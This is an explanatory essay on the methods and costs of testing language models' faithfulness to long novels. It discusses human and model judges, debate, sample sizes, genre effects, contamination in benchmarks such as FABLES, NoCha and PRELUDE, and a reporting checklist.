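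Explanations are more persuasive than highlights, which is a problem when the explanations are wrong. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) had 80 crowd workers check factual claims with different kinds of help. Workers who read a model's explanation were right about 74% of the time, nearly the same as those who read Wikipedia passages, and they worked faster. But when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy dropped to about 35%, compared with 54% for those with passages.

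The researchers then showed workers one explanation of why the claim might be true and another of why it might be false. This made workers less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but they did no better overall than those given the passages. Giving workers both passages and an explanation brought no clear benefit over passages alone.

GPT-4's suggestions had a similarly mixed effect in STORYSUMM, where the freelancers who saw them caught the most errors but also marked some accurate claims as errors. A sensible precaution is to have readers label each claim before they see the model's label. They can then recheck any claims where the two labels differ, and their original labels can still be used to measure agreement.

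Debate goes further by trying to remove the need for the checker to read the text. Two debaters who have the text argue for different answers, and a judge who hasn't read it chooses between them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, using stories from QuALITY and people as both debaters and judges. The debaters could show the judge quotations from the story. Judges chose the correct answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they instead talked to a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

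Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help, and model judges improved from 48% to 76%. An earlier experiment by Parrish and colleagues (2022) found no benefit from showing people a single argument for each of two answers, so the debate's format and the debaters' skill seem to matter.

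Debate could suit some of the hardest claims about novels. A debater that claims Patricia confronts June has to quote the scene, and if it can't, that is evidence that the scene doesn't exist. If one debater quotes a character's lie, the other can quote the passage that exposes it, but only if it finds that passage. Good results on QuALITY's short texts don't guarantee that debaters could do so in a book 20 times as long. Themes and implied feelings would also be hard to settle with a few quotations.

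For a project that already has readers, the most practical use of a judge may be to decide which claims they check first. In the 2024 test on FABLES, Claude 3 Opus rejected 72 of the 723 claims, so checking only those would have cost about $119 instead of $1,193 at the FABLES rate. The reader would have confirmed 41 errors and corrected 31 false alarms, but missed the other 28 errors. Also checking a random 100 of the 651 accepted claims would find about four of the missed errors, which is enough for a rough estimate of how many remain.

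### Testing a judge takes human labels

All these methods still depend on human labels. People want model judges because human labels are expensive, but they can trust a judge only as far as they have tested it against those labels. Likewise, the debate experiments could report accuracy only because people had already read the stories and agreed on the answers.

Testing a model judge takes many human labels, because only the unfaithful claims show how many errors it misses. Claude 3 Opus caught 41 of 69 unfaithful claims, or 59%, but with so few the 95% interval runs from 48% to 70%. Measuring a rate near 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 unfaithful claims. If 7.8% of claims are unfaithful, as in FABLES, readers have to label about 4,700 claims to find that many. At $1.65 per claim, this costs about $7,800, more than the entire FABLES dataset cost.

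Starting with existing labels is cheaper. Kim and colleagues published their FABLES labels, but copyright prevents them from sharing the books, so anyone testing a new judge must buy the e-books. FABLES has 247 unfaithful claims, enough to measure a catch rate near 60% to within about six points. Checking all 3,158 claims one at a time would cost about $770 at $2 per million tokens. Karpinska and colleagues keep NoCha's claims about recent books private to stop AI companies from training on them, so other teams need their help to test a judge on those books.

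Old labels can still mislead, because they cover the mistakes of old models. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (Zhong and Litman, 2025) compared automatic checkers on four collections of long-document summaries. Advanced checkers caught more of the errors in older summaries, but they still raised false alarms and had trouble with small errors. A checker that is good at catching events invented by GPT-3.5-Turbo may miss a subtle misreading by a model from 2026.

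Project teams can limit this risk by having readers label a few summaries from each new model they evaluate, including claims that the judge accepted. But a model as accurate as Claude 3 Opus was in FABLES makes only about one clearly unfaithful claim in 50. A reader who checked 500 of its claims, at a cost of about $825, would find only about ten such errors to test the judge on.

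## Spending a limited budget on a benchmark

Someone designing a benchmark on a fixed budget has to decide how many books to cover as well as how many claims to check. Ten errors in 500 claims are weak evidence of how often a model makes mistakes, and weaker if all 500 claims are about the same four novels. A model that confuses two brothers in the first chapter may get a dozen later claims about them wrong, and those errors are a poor guide to how it would handle another book.

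### More books or more claims per book

Scores can vary widely from book to book. *PRELUDE*, which asks models whether an invented backstory for a character fits the novel, gives results for each of its 13 books. Without seeing the text, GPT-4o got 70.9% of the items about Jules Verne's *In Search of the Castaways* right, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 51.2%. On *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils*, a martial arts novel by Louis Cha, GPT-4o got 50.0% and Gemini 75.6%. Each book had about 80 items, so a benchmark based on only one of them could have seemed large enough and still ranked the two models in the wrong order.

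Statisticians allow for this with a figure called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of claims per book, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the results for two claims about the same book. It is 0 if knowing one result doesn't help predict the other and 1 if the two always match. Dividing the total number of claims by the design effect gives the number of independent claims that would produce an equally precise average.

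Suppose ρ is 0.05. FABLES has 26 books with about 121 claims each, so its design effect is 1 + 120 × 0.05 = 7, and its claims are worth about 450 independent ones. The same number of claims spread over 52 books, about 60 for each, would be worth about 790. Checking more claims about the original 26 books could never reach that figure, because the limit for 26 books is 26 ÷ 0.05 = 520.

The value of 0.05 is an assumption, but two rough checks are possible. Karpinska and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in the models' answers to NoCha came from differences between the annotators who wrote the pairs. Most of their analyses imply a correlation of 0.03 to 0.04 between pairs by the same annotator. They didn't estimate the effect of the book, and two pairs about the same book probably have more in common than two pairs that only share a writer. The book-by-book scores in *PRELUDE*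 imply a lower ρ, about 0.02 for GPT-4o and 0.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though 13 books are too few for a firm estimate. The table shows how much the assumption matters.

| ρ | 26 books, 121 claims each | 52 books, 60 claims each | 210 books, 15 claims each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,430 | 1,960 | 2,760 |
| 0.02 | 930 | 1,430 | 2,460 |
| 0.05 | 450 | 790 | 1,850 |
| 0.10 | 240 | 450 | 1,310 |

More books are better in every row, but the advantage is much smaller when ρ is low.

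These figures limit which differences between models a benchmark can detect. Readers in FABLES marked 4.6% of GPT-4's claims unfaithful and 7.6% of GPT-4-Turbo's. Each model made about 24 claims per book, or some 620 in total, which are worth about 290 if ρ is 0.05. The margin of error on the three-point difference is then about four points, so chance could explain it. Claude 3 Opus's lead of 13 points over GPT-4 in faithful claims is well outside its margin of about six. (Both margins are probably a little too wide, because the models summarised the same books.)

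On the same assumption, NoCha's 1,001 pairs provide as much information as about 590 independent pairs, which is more than FABLES provides with three times as many claims. But Karpinska and colleagues could compare all six commercial models on only 354 pairs, because some books were too long for some models and the Gemini models refused others. GPT-4o got 58.2% of these pairs right and Claude 3 Opus got 50.8%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Researchers comparing models can expect to lose some data this way, or they can choose shorter books.

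Adding a book has its own costs, which limit how thinly a project can spread its claims. Survey statisticians have a formula for the best compromise:

best number of claims per book = √[(cost of adding a book ÷ cost of checking a claim) × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ]

At FABLES prices, checking a claim costs $1.65. Adding a book costs about $23 for the e-book and the models' summaries if a reader is already available. Recruiting a new annotator who has already read the book, through a survey and a paid trial, adds about $93, and paying someone to spend nine hours reading it adds about $164. The results below assume a budget of $5,200 and a ρ of 0.05.

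| Cost of adding a book | Best number of claims per book | Books | Worth in independent claims | Worth with 121 claims per book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $23, reader available | 16 | 105 | 960 | 400 |
| $116, new prior reader | 37 | 29 | 380 | 280 |
| $187, reader paid to read | 46 | 19 | 270 | 220 |

The first row requires a team of annotators who have read 105 recent novels between them, so it is less of a bargain than it looks. The table also leaves out the researchers' time, much of which is spent finding and training people. If ρ is 0.02, the best numbers of claims rise by about 60%.

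NoCha's writers ran out of good, difficult pairs after the first 10 to 15 per book, but by this arithmetic the limit seems to have done little harm. Writing 30 pairs instead of 15 about each of the 67 books would have raised the dataset's effective size from about 590 independent pairs to 820, while writing the extra pairs about 67 new books would have raised it to about 1,180.

Some questions require many claims about each book. Each reader in Kim and colleagues' study read five complete summaries and commented on them, which allowed the researchers to catalogue what the summaries left out and notice how much space they gave to endings. A random sample of 37 claims from those summaries would have been enough to estimate the error rate, but would not have revealed most of the omissions.

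### A second reader for every book or for some

Hiring second readers for all 26 books in FABLES would have cost $5,200 to $6,500, about as much as labelling 26 more books once. More books make a score more precise, but they don't correct wrong labels. It hardly matters if 3% of the labels are wrong when the best model gets 56% of pairs right, as GPT-4o did on NoCha, but once a model gets 97% right, many of its apparent mistakes may be the annotators'.

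Researchers who only want to know how reliable their labels are can have a sample checked. The table compares some ways to do this for a dataset like FABLES, with ρ again set to 0.05.

| Claims labelled twice | Number | Worth in independent claims | Fees for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims about all 26 books | 3,158 | 450 | $5,200–$6,500 |
| 20 claims about each of the 26 books | 520 | 270 | $860 |
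| All claims about 7 books | 850 | 120 | $1,400–$1,750 |
| The sample in FABLES, from 2 books | 115 | 30 | $400–$500 |

Checking 20 claims about every book gives the best value if the people already working on the project have read one another's books. Otherwise the project needs 26 more readers. Finding them would add about $2,400, and paying them to read would add about $4,300, which brings the total close to the price of labelling everything twice. In that case it is cheaper to sample whole books. The researchers should choose these books at random, because the ones that happen to have two readers are mostly bestsellers and may be easier to judge.

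The bottom row also applies to the 91.3% agreement that Kim and colleagues report. If their 115 claims carry only as much information as 30 independent ones, the 95% interval widens from 85%–95% to 76%–97%. NoCha's check of 152 claims cost less, at $285, and carries about as much information as 70 independent claims because it covered six books.

### Whose taste decides the books

When annotators choose the books, their tastes also affect what the benchmark measures. All 18 freelancers who worked on NoCha were women, as were four of the five volunteers. Karpinska and colleagues list the author, dialect and Goodreads genres of 62 recent books. Of these, 53 are labelled romance, mystery or fantasy, 47 are in American English, and nine are by men.

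This affects the scores because models handle some kinds of fiction better than others. The researchers sorted the books into three groups: historical (set in the real world before the Second World War), contemporary (set in the real world since then) and speculative (with magic, ghosts, invented technology or other unrealistic elements).

| Pairs labelled correctly | Historical | Contemporary | Speculative |
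|---|---|---|---|
| All six commercial models | 56.4% | 46.8% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.3% | 59.0% | 44.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 63.5% | 51.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 53.8% | 49.2% | 44.4% |
| Pairs in NoCha | 67 | 567 | 338 |

GPT-4o led Claude 3 Opus by eight points on contemporary fiction, but the three models were nearly level on speculative fiction. A benchmark made up entirely of fantasy novels might have concluded that there was little to choose between them. (The models didn't all attempt the same pairs, so the comparison is approximate.)

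Karpinska and colleagues suggest that a model can rely on what it already knows when the setting is realistic, but has to learn an invented world from the book. The speculative books were also longer, averaging 148,000 tokens against 115,000 for the contemporary ones. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the historical books had the highest scores despite averaging 133,000 tokens.

The historical result has the weakest support of the three. *Little Women*, *Anne of Green Gables* and *The Great Gatsby* all fit the definition of historical fiction and account for 45 of the 67 pairs, so contamination may have raised the score. In the researchers' tests, speculative fiction differed significantly from each of the other groups, but historical and contemporary fiction did not differ significantly from each other.

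The mix of genres can change a benchmark's overall score even when the models stay the same. At the average rates in the table, a collection that was four-fifths speculative and one-fifth contemporary would produce a score of 40.4%. Reversing the proportions would raise it to 45.2%. Researchers can account for this by reporting each genre's score separately and stating its weight in the total.

Measuring the difference between genres reliably takes far more books, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of a given size at the usual 5% threshold, a study needs roughly this many independent pairs in each genre:

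pairs per genre = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

For one model with an average score (*p*) of 43% and a gap (*d*) of eight points, each genre would need about 600 pairs if the pairs were independent. With 15 pairs per book and ρ at 0.05, the design effect is 1.7, so each genre needs about 1,020 pairs from 68 books, which is about the size of the whole NoCha dataset.

A smaller budget could still pay people to read ten recent historical novels and write 15 pairs about each. This would cost about $2,200 to $2,500, and the historical score would no longer depend mainly on classics. Advertising for readers of historical fiction would probably cost less. *PRELUDE* uses books chosen to vary in genre, popularity and original language, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*, *Rebecca* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, and 476 of its 795 items are in Chinese. But it had only four annotators,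 who each worked on books they already knew, so what they had read must have limited the choice here too.

### Secret claims and the cost of renewal

Karpinska and colleagues released only NoCha's 63 pairs about the four classics, and these are now nearly useless as a test of reading. The *PRELUDE* paper reports that GPT-4o labelled 80.2% of these public claims correctly without seeing the books, and 73.8% when given relevant excerpts. In 2024, given the complete books, GPT-4o correctly labelled 77% of the NoCha claims it was tested on.

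Contamination helps some models more than others, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from each score. GPT-4o got 11 of the 15 pairs about *The Great Gatsby* right (73%), but only 57% of pairs about books from 2023 and 53% of pairs about books from 2024. Claude 3 Opus got about half right whether the book was a classic or a new release.

Keeping the other pairs private protects them for longer, but outsiders can't check the labels for errors, and NoCha's team has to run and pay for the tests of every new model. Each test also sends the claims, without the answers, to the company that runs the model, so they aren't entirely secret.

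One compromise is to publish a random half of the claims about recent books and keep the other half private. If a later model does much better on the published half, its developers have probably trained it on those claims. Comparing scores on NoCha's public and private claims can't show this, because all the public claims are about old books and nearly all the private ones are about new books.

Even private claims lose their value as reviews and summaries of the books enter training data, which is why Karpinska and colleagues promised to keep adding new novels. At their rates, writing 150 pairs about ten new books would cost $450 to $750, and the e-books would cost about $120. The researchers spent about 19 minutes on each original pair. At that pace, the new pairs would take them another 48 hours, which would cost $860 to $1,440 at the annotators' wage. Testing ten models at $2 to $5 per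 million tokens would add $760 to $1,910. The total is about $2,200 to $4,200 for every ten books, and replacing all 67 books would cost $15,000 to $28,000.

New claims may also be easier or harder than the old ones, so a model that scores five points higher on this year's set than its predecessor did on last year's isn't necessarily better. To compare scores across the two sets, researchers need to run some of the same models on both before companies withdraw the older models.

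### New claims about old books

*PRELUDE* avoids some of this expense by asking new questions about books that models already know. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote backstories for characters in these books. In one, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, travels to India and studies an ancient medical text that makes him an expert on poisons. The annotators rejected it because Faria never shows this expertise in the novel. No website discusses this invented journey, so a model can't have memorised the answer.

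Each annotator had read the books several times and took about 10 minutes per backstory. All 795 backstories would have taken about 132 hours and cost $2,400 at the FABLES wage, or about $3 each. This is nearly twice the cost of checking a claim in FABLES, but new backstories are almost unlimited, and readers of famous novels are easy to find.

The questions are harder to settle than NoCha's, because the novel doesn't describe the events in the backstory. During a trial round, annotators sometimes explained away a contradiction by imagining another event between the backstory and the novel. The researchers told them to assume that nothing happened in between, and to believe what characters say unless the book later exposes it as a lie. The annotators still disagreed about some backstories. One implied that a monk in *Demi-Gods and Semi-Devils* was still a formidable fighter at about 120,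 and they couldn't agree on whether that was too old in a novel with several healthy centenarians.

After training, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.78. Three other people who knew the books answered 82% of a 100-item sample correctly. Guessing would get 50%, so human performance is 32 points above guessing, compared with 47 on single claims in NoCha. A narrower range makes it harder to tell models apart with the same number of items.

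Knowing the book still helps a model, even if it can't have memorised the answer. On the same 100 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.7% right without any text and 63.3% with about 20,000 tokens of excerpts. The researchers didn't test models with complete books, which average about 408,000 tokens. Their results are therefore better evidence of how models reason from memory and from excerpts than of how they read a whole novel.

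A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason, and checking reasons takes more of the annotators' time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave both the right answer and a valid reason for only 43% of the sample, compared with 79% for people. The researchers checked reasons for only the best-performing systems because the work was laborious. Karpinska and colleagues checked models' explanations for only seven of NoCha's 67 books, and had read all seven themselves. The share of correct labels with a faulty explanation ranged from 17% for Claude 3 Opus to 66% for Gemini Flash 1.5.

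### What a benchmark should report

Readers can judge these choices only if researchers describe them, and many don't. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined 284 papers in which people evaluated long texts written by models, all from language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. They looked for 20 details needed to judge or repeat the evaluation. Half of the papers gave seven or fewer, and none gave all 20.

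Only 29% of the papers mentioned pay, and 65% didn't name a recruitment platform. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that the source of the annotators was given for 90% of annotation tasks, but "students" would count as a source without naming a platform. None of the papers used a power analysis to decide how many items they needed. The figure of 68 books per genre came from that kind of calculation.

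Mei and colleagues gave credit for any information, however vague, so actual reporting is probably worse. Their coders also agreed only moderately in a trial on five papers, with a kappa of 0.51 for yes-or-no questions, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

The checklist below adapts their criteria to books and adds questions that apply only to long texts. The last column gives the share of the 284 papers that reported the closest equivalent.

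| Question | What to look for | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| How large is the dataset? | The number of books as well as claims, and the range of claims per book | 85% gave the number of items |
| Who chose the books? | Genres, languages and publication dates, with scores for each large group | Not counted |
| Who were the annotators? | Where they came from and what they earned, including any pay for reading | 35% named a platform, 29% mentioned pay |
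| How did they know the book? | When they read it, and whether anyone tested them | 14% gave any entry requirements |
| What did they have to decide? | The full instructions, with rules for inference and outside knowledge | 52% |
| How well did they agree? | Agreement before discussion, and the number of books and claims it covers | 46% gave agreement, 17% the number of items behind it |
| What happened to disputed claims? | Who decided, and how many claims the researchers dropped | 31% |
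| How precise are the scores? | Margins of error that treat claims about the same book as related | 10% gave any margin or similar figure |
| Could a model know the answers already? | Scores without the book, and publication dates compared with the end of each model's training data | Not counted |
| Can anyone else check or repeat the test? | Which claims are public, who can run the private ones, and plans for new books | Not counted |

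NoCha does well on most of these questions. Karpinska and colleagues report the platform, the pay, the instructions, the agreement and the number of pairs for almost every book. They also tested whether differences between models and genres could be due to chance. The tests account for variation between pairs and between annotators but not between books, so some of the differences that Karpinska and colleagues report as significant may depend on which novels the annotators happened to have read.
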